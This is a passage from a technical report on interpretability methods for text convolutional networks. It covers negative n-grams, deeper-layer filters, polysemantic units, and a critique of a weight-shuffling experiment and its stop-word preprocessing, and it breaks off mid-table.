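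Recent work on other networks uses much the same approach. *DUNE* (2026) comes closest, because it clusters the contributions that the previous layer's units make to a unit's activation. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should produce three clusters. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) study language models and cluster the activating texts by meaning instead. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, always divides them into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster.

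PRISM also includes a check that would suit text CNNs. It measures how well a neuron's activation separates texts written to fit a description from ordinary texts. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions reached an average AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Descriptions based on clusters of random sentences still reached 0.68. Much of this comes from picking the best of five, since the average over all five descriptions was 0.54 for random clusters and 0.65 for real ones. Anyone naming the clusters of a text CNN could also try to name a few random sets of n-grams and see how often they get a convincing name.

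### Negative n-grams

The last step looks for negative n-grams. Starting from a high-scoring n-gram, Jacovi and colleagues search the rejected ones for those that differ in only a few words, usually one. The electronics filter that scores "not" at −3.4 in its second slot provides these examples:

| N-gram | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
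| is probably good | 2.3 | −1.66 | 2.8 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.3 | −1.88 | 2.8 | 3.22 |
| is only good | 2.3 | −2.82 | 2.8 | 2.28 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The second slot lowers the score for hedged praise as well as for negation, since "probably" and "only" reduce it, as do "no" and "not". The published list doesn't include the threshold, but it must be above 4.66, because "not very satisfied", another of the filter's negative n-grams, gets that score.

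A near-copy can fall below the threshold because it has lost the word that contributed most of the score, or because it keeps that word but has a strongly negative score in another slot. Jacovi and colleagues are more interested in the second kind, which they call Case 2, because it shows what the filter excludes. To identify it, they drop the most negative slot scores, one for each changed word, and check whether the remaining total would pass the threshold. For example, "'m not pleased" totals 4.24, but would total 7.64 without the −3.4 for "not".

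The test is only a heuristic, and its outcome can depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, "is not good" would count as Case 2, because it has 5.1 points without "not". The phrase "is extremely limited" would also count, because it has 5.54 points without "limited", even though it was made by replacing the word of praise in "is extremely useful". With a threshold of 6, neither would count.

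A negative n-gram needs at least two slots to belong to Case 2, because one word has to lower the score of another. The network in Koupaee and Wang's *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (2018) has 100 filters of width 1, so each filter scores "not" on its own. Koupaee and Wang displayed each word as its 100 scores and each phrase as the highest score from each filter. Some of these values reversed between two sentences that differed only in the word "not". Sentences with an intensifier or a stronger word like "breathtaking" had higher values than plainer ones. The network labeled "too slowly" and "occasionally annoying" negative separately and "very negative" when they were joined.

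Global max-pooling accounts for part of the results from which Koupaee and Wang conclude that the network captures negation and intensity. Adding a word to a text can raise a filter's pooled value but never lower it. "Not" therefore changes only the filters in which it outscores every other word, whatever it negates. Likewise, two clauses together have pooled values at least as high as those of either clause alone. The network did learn the difference between "good" and "breathtaking", but as a difference between single words.

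Koupaee and Wang's error analysis fits this reading. The network labelled 93.2% of the test phrases correctly in the two-class task. It classified the question "Isn't it great?" as negative and misclassified a sentence in which "no" applies to a long list of "fantastic" things. Koupaee and Wang attribute 23.7% of the errors to such failures to follow a sentence and 39.5% to metaphors. They say wider filters would help but not solve the problem. The network also classified "a very average science fiction film" as positive, mainly because of "science". Recording the phrases a positive filter responds to would reveal such a word if it passed the threshold in enough reviews.

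### A complete summary card

Here are the results for toy filter A in the form that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, based on the four reviews from the purity example plus "the great film" and "the dull film". The card also includes the filter's output weight and influence:

| Item | Filter A |
|---|---|
| Class identity | Positive (output weight +1) |
| Influence | 0.87 |
| Threshold | 1 |
| Purity | 3 of 4 reviews (75%); the network labels 3 of all 6 positive |
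| Coverage | 4 of 6 reviews (67%) |
| **Cluster 1** | "Great" as the second word (2 of 4 picks) |
| Top n-grams | very great: 2.25 (0.25 + 2); the great: 2 (0 + 2) |
| Negative n-grams | not great: −1 (−3 + 2), Case 2; the dull: −2 (0 − 2) |
| **Cluster 2** | "Great" as the first word (2 of 4 picks) |
| Top n-grams | great film: 1 (1 + 0), in two reviews |
| Negative n-grams | dull film: −1 (−1 + 0); the film: 0 (0 + 0) |

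Filter A's card can be used to predict a mistake. "Not great" falls below the threshold, but "great film", in the second cluster, passes. Filter A therefore still responds to "not great film" as praise once it moves one word along. Filter B has to offset this, and its card would show whether it does. Without the clusters, one would see only that A responds to "great" and not to "not great".

For a trained filter, the card should also list the review collection and the sample size, because the thresholds and phrases depend on both. If few reviews reach the threshold, reporting this is better than naming the filter after them.

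### Correlation and cause

A high purity shows that a filter's strong signals accompany a certain label, but not that they produce it. Suppose the toy network had an extra filter with A's weights but an output weight of 0.001. In the six reviews it would have the same threshold, purity, clusters and negative n-grams as A, yet practically no effect on the predictions. A value below the threshold can also decide a review. When the purity requirement raised A's threshold to 2.25, A's score of 1 for "great film" fell below it but still decided the review. Purity is therefore useful for choosing which phrases to list, but not for measuring a filter's contribution.

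*Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) uses text CNNs to look for phrases that influence how people or institutions respond to a text. It lists the highest-scoring phrases for each filter, leaving out filters whose activations hardly vary. In one test, the network learned to predict which of 28,386 posts on the Chinese social media platform Weibo an automatic censor would block. The censor reveals which blacklisted phrases it found, so the filters' top phrases could be checked against them. The top phrases pointed to five of the blacklisted phrases, including "Wuhan virus", the most common one.

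The other test shows why such phrases are better treated as hypotheses. Ayers and colleagues trained a network to predict whether companies answered consumer complaints in time. A filter for credit disputes and one for banking processes had nearly equal output weights, 0.77 and 0.75. In a regression on new complaints, the first had an estimated effect of 0.01, with an interval that included zero, and the second had an estimated effect of 0.32. Even these estimates are causal only under strong assumptions. Ayers and colleagues recommend a controlled experiment where possible, with texts that differ only in the feature being tested.

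### What the corpus leaves out

The procedure can find only phrases that occur in the reviews it runs on, which can make its results misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people handling objects. On average, the neurons showed 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

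Annotators also saw patterns that arose by chance. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of 29 sets of ten random sentences, and both saw one in four of those sets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists such illusions among the weaknesses of explaining a unit by its strongest examples.

A first-layer filter in a text CNN is less likely than a BERT neuron to seem to detect different things in different collections of text, since it gives an n-gram the same score wherever it appears. But the phrases selected for the filter, its threshold and its name still depend on the collection. A filter that responds to "go wrong" would look like a detector of praise on Yelp, where reviewers write "you can't go wrong", and of complaints in a repair forum.

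A single threshold can also exclude some of the phrases a filter responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts often occupy different parts of a language-model neuron's activation range. If a text CNN filter gives moderate scores to a second family of phrases, they may all fall below the threshold and be left out of the clustering. Repeating the clustering with a lower required purity, and on reviews from another source, would show whether the named families remain and whether new ones appear.

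## Reading the second and deeper layers

The methods described so far work because a first-layer filter's weights multiply word embeddings directly. In network (b), a second-layer filter's weights multiply the outputs of first-layer filters, so no word embedding can be matched to them. Marzban and Crick analysed only the first layer's weights and left the deeper layers to future work, including the 16 second-layer filters that everything must pass through to reach the dense layer.

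### How many words a deeper unit covers

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a general formula for the receptive field of a unit in layer L:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of layer l, and $s_i$ is the number of positions by which layer i moves at each step. Each layer adds its width minus one, multiplied by the distance in words between neighbouring units of the layer below. For network (b), this gives (own calculation):

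| Layer | Width | Step | Distance between units, in words | Receptive field, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Local pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 |
| Second convolution | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 |
| Local pooling | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 + 1 × 2 = 16 |

The same article shows how to find the words that feed a particular unit. Unit t after the last pooling covers words 4t − 3 to 4t + 12, so the last of the 59 units ends at word 248. The final two words of the 250-word input cannot affect the label, because the second convolution has 119 positions and pooling in pairs drops the last one (own calculation).

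A table of scores like the one for the first layer would be far too large here. The first layer's table was small because each word contributed separately. If words contribute jointly, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of 14 words, or about 10⁶¹ entries for network (b)'s vocabulary (own calculation).

### Why word scores no longer add up

No single first-layer filter can give high scores to "the great" and "not dull" and low scores to "not great" and "the dull". A second-layer filter can. Let filter Q add the outputs of toy filter A and of filter D, which responds only to "not dull":

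| Phrase | Output of A | Output of D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| the great | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| not dull | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| not great | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the dull | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is possible because ReLU turns D's score of −4 for "the great" into 0. Without ReLU, the −4 would more than cancel A's 2 points. With ReLU, replacing "the" with "not" lowers Q by 2 before "great" and raises it by 2 before "dull", so "not" has no fixed score in Q.

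Local pooling also stops the words' contributions from adding up, because a word that raises the score of the weaker of two neighbouring n-grams has no effect until that score exceeds the other's.

Multiplying the weights of the two layers together skips the first layer and gives every word a direct score again, but these scores can hide a word's effect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call these products expanded weights and often use them to study image networks. For Q, the first slots of A and D add up to (0.5, −0.5), while their second slots, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel. The second word therefore appears to have no effect on Q, although it is the only difference between "not dull" and "not great". Voss and colleagues describe the same failure in units that detect the edges of objects. Such a unit responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on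 the other, in either order. The two cases cancel in the expanded weights, so fine detail appears to have no effect on the unit.

### Reading weights through the names of filters

The three main ways to describe a deeper unit are to name the first-layer filters and read the second-layer weights as combinations of those names, to collect the real texts that activate the unit most, and to feed it constructed texts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used all three on an image network in *Zoom In*. Real examples show how a unit responds in practice and may reveal a second kind of text that activates it. Constructed examples are better evidence of cause because the researcher controls everything in them.

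Voss and colleagues compare the use of names to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to give the stored values variable names before the instructions make sense. In a text CNN, the summary cards of the first-layer filters can supply the names. Consider a second-layer filter R of width 2 that slides over the toy filters' outputs after local pooling by 2. Its first slot has weight +1 for filter C, its second slot has weight +1 for filter A, all other weights are 0, and the bias is −2. C responds to "dull" and A to "great", so R should respond to criticism followed by praise. A five-word text gives R exactly two positions to read:

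| Text | C, first position | A, second position | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dull film very great | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| the dull film not great | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the great film very dull | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The description predicts all three results. Now take filter S, which has weight −3 for filter B in its first slot, +1 for A in its second, and no bias. If we call B the negation filter, S should respond to praise unless a negation comes earlier:

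| Text | B, first position | A, second position | Score of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film the very great | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| not the film very great | 2 | 2.25 | −3.75 |
| the great film very great | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The third text contains no negation, yet ReLU sets S to 0, as it does for the second, because B also gives a point to "great" and S multiplies that point by −3. Calling B a "negation filter" left out this minor response, which was enough to make the description of S as a praise detector wrong, since praise in the first half of the text switches S off.

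Olah and colleagues explain why this gets worse with depth. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. In network (b), each second-layer filter has 160 weights. If every first-layer filter responded to two families of phrases, as the Yelp filter for praise and "go wrong" does, each weight would cover two combinations of phrase family and slot, for a total of 320.

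As in the output layer, one should multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input before ranking the inputs. Even then, a list of the ten strongest inputs leaves out 150 others. Voss and colleagues also focus on the largest weights, but they admit they don't know how much the many small ones matter.

### How position changes a phrase's effect

A first-layer filter scores a phrase the same wherever it appears, but R does not. If we add another "the" at the front of "the dull film very great" and another "film" at the end, R's highest score drops from 2.25 to 0.5. The added words are neutral, but they change which n-grams local pooling compares. This puts "the dull" and "very great" two pooled positions apart instead of one, and R reads only neighbouring positions.

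In network (b), shifting a passage by an even number of words shifts its second-layer scores without changing their values. After the second pooling, this holds only for shifts that are multiples of four words. Adding one adjective to the opening sentence of a review can therefore slightly change the network's scores for every later phrase.

Flattening makes position matter even when text shifts by exactly four words, because the same 16 values are then multiplied by a different set of 16 × 128 = 2,048 weights in the dense layer. It also matters whether Marzban and Crick padded short reviews at the start or the end, which they don't specify. If the zeros come first, the early positions are empty for short reviews, and the dense layer can learn about openings there only from long reviews.

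One can still summarise the effect of position by averaging weights over many reviews. Reviews that activate the same dense units share one linear rule, which has a separate weight for each second-layer filter at each position. Averaging these weights gives each of the 16 filters a curve with 59 points. If a filter's curve stays above zero, and its weights in individual reviews do too, the filter effectively has a positive class identity. If the curve crosses zero, the description has to specify which label the filter supports in each part of the review. Marzban and Crick published no such curves, so it is unclear how much position matters in their network. Global max-pooling after the second convolution would have removed this dependence on absolute position, though not the effect of pooling in pairs.

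### Repeating a phrase to test a unit

The most thorough study of deeper units in text CNNs relies on real sentences and constructed text. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, examined networks that read text character by character, so even the first layer has no word embeddings to look up. Three of the networks had four layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units, and classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, AG News articles by topic, or encyclopedia entries by type. The other four were translation networks with 15 layers of 1,024 units. A unit here is what this report calls a filter, and its activation for a sentence is its average output over all positions:

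$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{l} A_u^{l}(s)$$

where $A_u^l(s)$ is the output of unit u at position l of sentence s and Z is the number of positions. For each unit, Na and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the whole training set through the network and kept the ten sentences with the highest activation.
2. They split these sentences into candidate concepts. A parser supplied every word and phrase in the grammatical structure, and another program split words into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts, such as "ball" and "s".
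3. They repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball") and measured the unit's activation.
4. They assigned the three candidates with the highest activation to the unit.

Repetition makes candidates of different lengths comparable. Without it, longer phrases tended to score higher because they contain more that can activate a unit. Removing a candidate from the sentence and measuring the drop in activation also favoured long phrases, since removing "hit the ball" removes "hit" as well. A third measure, which compared how often a candidate occurred in the top sentences and in the whole training set, favoured long phrases because they are rare.

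The toy filters show how repetition works and where it can mislead. These are their average outputs after ReLU when each text is repeated many times:

| Repeated text | Filter A | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 0 |
| very great | 1.88 | 0 |
| great film | 1.5 | 0 |
| not great | 0.5 | 0 |
| dull | 0 | 0 |
| not dull | 0 | 1 |

For D, the method finds the combination "not dull" and correctly rejects "dull" alone. For A, the top candidate is "great", but its 3 points come from the n-gram "great great", which hardly anyone writes. A outputs 0 for "not great", but the phrase still gets half a point because repeating it also creates the n-gram "great not". A deeper unit has a larger receptive field, so it covers even more of these artificial sequences.

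Na and colleagues report three concepts for every unit, however many things it responds to, so a unit that responds to five things would have at least two left out. If D's ten top sentences contained only these six candidates, its second and third concepts would be arbitrary picks among texts that give it an activation of 0.

### What the selectivity test measures

To check the concepts, Na and colleagues define a unit's selectivity as

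$$\text{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s} a_u(s) - \min_{s} a_u(s)}$$

The average activation $\mu_-$ comes from training sentences that contain none of the unit's concepts, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all training sentences. The experiments used four kinds of text for $\mu_+$. In every dataset, the repeated concepts had the highest average selectivity by a clear margin, followed by single copies of the concepts and training sentences that contained them. Random training sentences had the lowest, near zero. The order was the same with one, five or ten concepts per unit instead of three.

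Repeated text ranks first, but this is weak evidence because Na and colleagues had chosen the concepts for their high activation when repeated. Toy filter A gives the same result. Suppose its only concept is "great" and the training set is "the very great film", "the film not great", "the dull film" and "the film". Selectivity is then 2.4 for repeated "great", 0.5 for the texts that contain "great", and 0.25 on average for a random text. The 2.4 means that the repeated text activates A far more than any real text in the set does.

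The training sentences that contain a concept are better evidence, because people wrote them and most were not among the ten used to find that concept. Selectivity was higher for these sentences than for random ones, so the concepts at least partly describe how the units respond to ordinary language. Sentences from outside the training set would have made the test stronger.

Na and colleagues also count over 90% of the units in every layer as interpretable because a repeated concept activates them more than their top-activating real sentences do. This is a weak test because repeating a phrase triggers the unit throughout the text, while a real sentence may trigger it once. A unit with several unrelated meanings can also easily pass.

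Many individual results are nevertheless convincing. A first-layer unit in one of the classification networks responded to years such as "1999" and "1969", and a last-layer unit in a translation network responded to "sure", "know" and "aware". The concepts for one last-layer unit in a classification network included "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", each of which occurred only once in the top ten sentences. The unit apparently responds to a general tone, and the method can only identify phrases that carry it.

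### What changes with depth

Na and colleagues sorted the concepts into morphemes, words and phrases of two to five words. Morphemes and words were more common in the first layer than in later layers, and phrases were rarer. In the translation networks, most of the change happened within the first few layers. When they retrained the network with different numbers of encoder layers, translation quality changed little above six layers but fell sharply below four.

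The shift towards phrases partly follows from the architecture, as Na and colleagues acknowledge. The classification networks start with a convolution three characters wide, followed by blocks of convolutions of the same width. If the first block has two convolutions and no pooling, each of its final units covers seven characters (own calculation), too few for "very disappointing". A phrase that long can rank highly for such a unit only through fragments of its words. The result therefore shows that deeper units use their larger receptive fields, but it doesn't show what they do with the phrases.

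Some concepts were assigned to many units and others to very few. In the last layer of the AG News network, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training data. Its correlation with the concept's effect on the loss, the error that training minimises, was 0.492. Na and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the concept with meaningless characters and recording how much the loss changed. (The printed formula subtracts the loss after replacement from the original loss, which would make useful concepts negative, so the order is probably a slip.)

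These correlations fit the idea that networks devote more units to common and useful concepts, but the method itself also favors frequent words. They are more likely to appear among a unit's ten top sentences and so to become candidates. The effect on the loss is averaged over all sentences, so a word that occurs in more of them has more chances to change it. Comparing concepts of similar frequency would show whether usefulness matters apart from frequency.

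One could adapt the procedure to network (b) by collecting the 14-word passages that most activate each second-layer filter, then inserting each candidate phrase into ordinary reviews in place of a neutral phrase of equal length. Inserting the phrase only once per review would avoid sequences like "great great great". Trying both odd and even starting positions would show the effect of pooling in pairs. The top passages should come from more than one collection of texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend after studying BERT.

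### Separating a unit's meanings

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such units are hard to avoid in a narrow layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that one concept per neuron requires at least as many neurons as concepts. The second layer of network (b) has 16 filters, so either it misses most of what reviewers write about or some filters respond to several concepts. Polysemantic units also complicate experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a polysemantic neuron mixes the causal paths of all its concepts, so switching it off tests them all at once.

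In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) separate such meanings in an image network. One of its filters was important for recognising both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They measured how much each filter in the previous layer contributed to it for each class. The two patterns of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below their cut-off of 0.5, so they treated the filter as having two meanings. They then replaced it with one copy for each meaning, removing from each the connections that mainly served the other. They also added a third copy that subtracts what the first two have in common, which kept the network's output the same. Across all filters that met the criterion, the first copy had 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −9% on the other's, and the second copy had 125% and −21%.

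This method needs class labels, which limits its use for sentiment. With only two classes, it could separate a filter's response to positive reviews from its response to negative ones, but it could not separate the filter's responses to two kinds of praise.

*DUNE* finds the groups by clustering the contributions, so it needs no labels. It then divides the unit's weights among several subunits whose values always add up to the unit's original value before ReLU. In an image transformer, this raised a score for how well a unit's top examples belong together from 36.2 to 64.9, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The next-best method on that score reached 56.9 and lowered accuracy to 82.9%. DUNE has so far covered only linear layers and convolutions of width 1, but the same arithmetic should work for a second-layer filter in network (b), because at any one position the filter is a weighted sum of 160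 numbers.

It would not solve the problem with filter B, however. A second-layer filter that takes B as input applies the same weight to B's responses to "not" and "great", so the two contributions differ only in size. A reader would first have to split B by slot, since "not" scores in the first and "great" in the second. This would show which word had activated B in a given text, but the two words would still not have separate weights, because the second layer receives only the sum of their scores after ReLU.

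Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool that shows example texts for each feature and how its activation relates to the predicted class. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to extract concepts that influence a classifier. Both papers deal with language models. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use any of these methods to separate the meanings of units in a text CNN.

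The obstacle is probably lack of interest more than the computation required. Network (b)'s 45,000 training reviews would supply about 2.7 million sets of 16 second-layer values (own calculation), and a small autoencoder could learn from them quickly. But it would reproduce those values only approximately, so a description based on its features could differ from the network's decisions. Each feature's effect on the label would also still depend on where it appears in the review.

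## Measuring what a layer contributes by shuffling and freezing it

A researcher can also test a layer without interpreting its weights, by damaging it in a controlled way and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. Marzban and Crick tested the first layer of network (b) this way in 2020. They concluded that the values of the weights account for about 70% of what the layer contributes, and their order for only 30%. If this were right, a description of network (b) could leave out most detail about the order of words within an n-gram and still be mostly complete. But they let the rest of the network retrain after the damage, and they had probably removed "not" from every review beforehand.

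### The experiment and its arithmetic

Marzban and Crick built each damaged network in four steps:

1. Copy the trained first layer, with its 32 filters of five slots each, into a new network with the same architecture.
2. Shuffle the slots, either within each filter or across all 160 places in the layer.
3. Freeze this layer, so that further training can't change it.
4. Give the later layers new random weights and train them for five epochs, as in the original network.

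For comparison, they trained another network on top of a frozen first layer with random weights. The paper's count of 160 shuffled units implies that the 100 weights of a slot move together, though the paper doesn't state this outright.

| First layer | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, intact | 93.24% | 83.19% | |
| Slots shuffled within filters | 90.18% | 81.37% | 1.82 |
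| Slots shuffled across filters | 87.64% | 78.45% | 2.92 |
| Random | 81.11% | 67.93% | 10.52 |

The intact network is 15.26 points above the one with the random layer, and Marzban and Crick treat this difference as the layer's contribution. Shuffling across filters costs 1.82 + 2.92 = 4.74 points and leaves 10.52, which gives the two shares:

$$\frac{10.52}{15.26} \approx 69\%, \qquad \frac{4.74}{15.26} \approx 31\%$$

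The 31% combines two kinds of damage. Shuffling within a filter changes which word position each slot is matched with, and this accounts for a loss of 1.82 points, or 12% of the total. The other 19% comes from breaking up the filters, so that slots no longer add their scores together as they did before. Only the 12% concerns word order in the usual sense. The shuffle within filters is also incomplete, because a random rearrangement of five slots leaves one of them in its old place on average.

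On the test set of about 5,000 reviews, a loss of 1.82 points is roughly 91 reviews, or about 2.4 times the standard error of a difference between two independent results. Random variation in the choice of test reviews is therefore unlikely to explain the loss, but it gives the 31% share a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 40% (own calculations). The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, which nobody can estimate because Marzban and Crick report only one run of each kind. The split also depends on the measure. On training accuracy, order would account for 5.60 of 12.13 points, or 46%.

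The intact network may also have had a small advantage. In the preprint, Marzban and Crick call the held-out tenth of the reviews a validation set, which usually means data for choosing settings. In the published version, they call it a test set and mention a random search for good settings. If they judged that search on these reviews, the settings they chose suit the intact network in particular.

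### What a shuffled layer can still do

A filter with shuffled slots gives an n-gram the score the original filter would give to the same words in a different order. If we swap the two slots of toy filter A, "great not" scores −1, as "not great" did before, and "not great" rises from −1 to 1. The filter still detects "great", because the word now scores 2 in the first slot instead of the second.

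A more serious kind of damage is to leave A's slots in order but exchange its second slot with filter C's. The table shows the deciding sum in each case:

| Text | Intact | A's slots swapped | A and C exchange second slots | Same exchange, new output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the very great film | 1.25 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| the film not great | −3 | −2 | −5 | −0.2 |
| the dull film | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
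| the film great | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1.8 |

After the swap within A, the first three texts keep their labels, though two have smaller margins. "Not great" now counts partly as praise, but filter B still outweighs it. In "the film great", "great" is the last word, so it never reaches the slot that would give it 2 points. The sum is 0, which counts as negative, so the label changes. In a 250-word review, very few words are that close to the end.

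Swapping A and C makes A respond to "dull" and C to "great". With the old output weights, the network misclassifies three of the four texts. Changing A's output weight from +1 to −1 and C's from −1 to +1.4 makes all four classifications correct again, even though the slots stay shuffled.

Retraining gives network (b) the same opportunity on a much larger scale. The layer still has all 160 slots with their original word scores, and the later layers can learn from scratch how to use them. They can also recover some word order, because the second convolution has its own five slots and covers 14 words. The loss of 4.74 points therefore measures how much less information the later layers can get from a shuffled layer. This loss can be small even if the original network relied heavily on order, as long as a new network can find another way to the same labels.

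The experiment also lacks a control network in which the intact first layer is copied and frozen and the other layers are retrained in the same way. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, included this control for eight-layer image networks. Keeping the first one or two layers and retraining the rest did not lower accuracy on the same task, but keeping the first four or five did. The original layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and the new upper layers could not recover that adaptation.

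This result suggests that freezing a single first layer does little harm by itself. It might even help in network (b), because training lasts only five epochs and the later layers would have finished filters to work with from the start. If the missing control scored above 83.19%, the true drop from shuffling would be larger than the published one.

### Negation and the stop-word list

Word order matters most for sentiment when one word changes the effect of another, as in "not great". If Marzban and Crick applied NLTK's stop-word list unchanged, they removed "not" before training. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English lists, most of which would also have removed it. The version of NLTK's list printed in the tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* also includes "but" and "nor". According to NLTK's guide, stop words usually have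 little content and don't help to tell one text from another, but this is plainly untrue of "not" in a review.

The list could have missed contractions. NLTK's tokenizer, which splits text into words, turns "didn't" into "did" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found "n't" on only one of the lists, which wasn't NLTK's. But "n't" probably didn't survive the removal of punctuation and non-dictionary words. Some negative words, such as "never" and "without", are not on NLTK's list and probably remained.

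In the toy vocabulary, removing "the", "very" and "not" turns "the very great film" into "great film" and "the film not great" into "film great". The toy network gives both a sum of 1 and labels both positive. The two texts still differ in word order, but that difference no longer reflects the reviewers' opinions. Removing such words therefore probably eliminated most of the phrases that could have shown the value of order before Marzban and Crick shuffled any slots.

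Even with "not" in place, word order adds little to accuracy on ordinary test sentences. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) turned sentences into lists of numbers using random weights and trained only a linear classifier on them. Its simplest encoder multiplies every embedding by a random matrix with 4,096 rows and pools the results over the sentence, so it ignores word order. With max-pooling, it is equivalent to 4,096 untrained filters of width 1. It reached 77.4% on MR, the set of short movie reviews that Jacovi and colleagues also used.

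An echo state network, a recurrent network that reads the words one after another and has random, fixed internal weights, does take order into account and reached 78.1%. The two encoders were also tested on a task that depends on order, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The encoder that ignores order scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing (50%), and the echo state network scored 62.9%. Taking order into account therefore added 13 points on this task but less than one point on movie reviews. A small loss from shuffling may reflect how little word order matters for classifying the reviews more than whether the filters detect it.

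### The random layer as a baseline

Both shares in the 70/30 claim are calculated with the random layer's 67.93% in the denominator. Random filters still pass on mixtures of the word embeddings, although Marzban and Crick describe the first layer of this network as contributing nothing while the remaining layers learn enough for modest success. The 15.26 points therefore measure the effect of training the layer, which could be quite different from the effect of having the layer at all. A network without a first convolution might well beat 67.93%, since its second convolution would receive all 100 numbers of every embedding directly.

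Wieting and Kiela found much smaller gaps between random and trained encoders. They compared their random encoders with InferSent, a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same embeddings for both. InferSent scored 79.7% on MR and 83.5% on SST-2, while the echo state network, one of the random encoders, scored 78.1% and 83.0%. The best random encoder trailed InferSent by an average of 1.7 points over ten tasks.

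Differences in training explain part of the contrast with network (b). InferSent was not trained on sentiment, whereas network (b)'s filters learned from labelled reviews, so a larger benefit is to be expected there. Still, 78.1% is within the 77.75 to 81.5% range that Scherp and colleagues give for fully trained text CNNs on short movie reviews.

The number of filters probably matters more. Wieting and Kiela expand each embedding from 300 numbers to 4,096, and a random expansion loses little. Network (b) compresses the 500 numbers of a five-word n-gram into 32. Training can find 32 mixtures that are useful for sentiment, but most random mixtures won't be. Wieting and Kiela tried sizes from 512 to 24,576, all far larger than 32, and accuracy generally rose with size.

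A weak baseline makes the share for values look large. If accuracy with the random layer had been 75%, the share for order would have been 58% with the same losses from shuffling (own calculation).

The random weights may also differ from the trained ones in size. Shuffling keeps every slot's length, but the slot lengths in a new random layer depend on the rule used to draw its weights. Wieting and Kiela draw each weight between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in an embedding. In network (b), this rule would give weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and a slot length of about 0.58 (own calculation). Marzban and Crick give neither their rule nor the length of the trained slots. If training made the slots longer, the later layers of the random network received weaker signals and may have needed more than five epochs to learn from them.

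Results with random layers are sensitive to such details. When Yosinski and colleagues randomized the first layers of their image network, accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. An earlier study of smaller networks had found random filters almost as good as trained ones. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that other layer sizes and starting weights might have helped, and note that their network with three random layers never converged in training.

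### Why all the slots share a cluster with most words

When Marzban and Crick clustered the word embeddings together with the slots, all 160 slots fell in the most crowded cluster, however many clusters they used. That cluster contained 85% of the words with five clusters, 36% with 100 and 11% with 2,000. They attributed this to training, but the slots may be there because short vectors are all close to zero.

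With five clusters, the published squared distances of all vectors from their cluster centres add up to 218,924, so the typical distance is roughly 3. With 2,000 clusters, it is about 1.2. If the first layer's 160 slots started out about 0.58 long, they all began close to zero compared with either distance (own calculations), so they very probably shared a cluster before training. Training may have moved them, but the fact that they share a cluster afterwards is no evidence that it did.

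Adding 160 untrained slots to the clustering would settle the matter. If they also end up in the crowded cluster, the result doesn't depend on what the filters learned. One could also scale every embedding and slot to length 1 before clustering, so that only direction counts. The clusters could then show whether the slots point towards words of praise and criticism or somewhere else.

### A better protocol

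An improved experiment would keep "not", "no" and "n't" in the reviews and train network (b) again from the beginning. It would then compare several versions of the first layer:

| First layer | Later layers | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, frozen | Retrained | The effect of freezing and retraining alone |
| Slots shuffled within filters | Unchanged | How much the original network relies on order |
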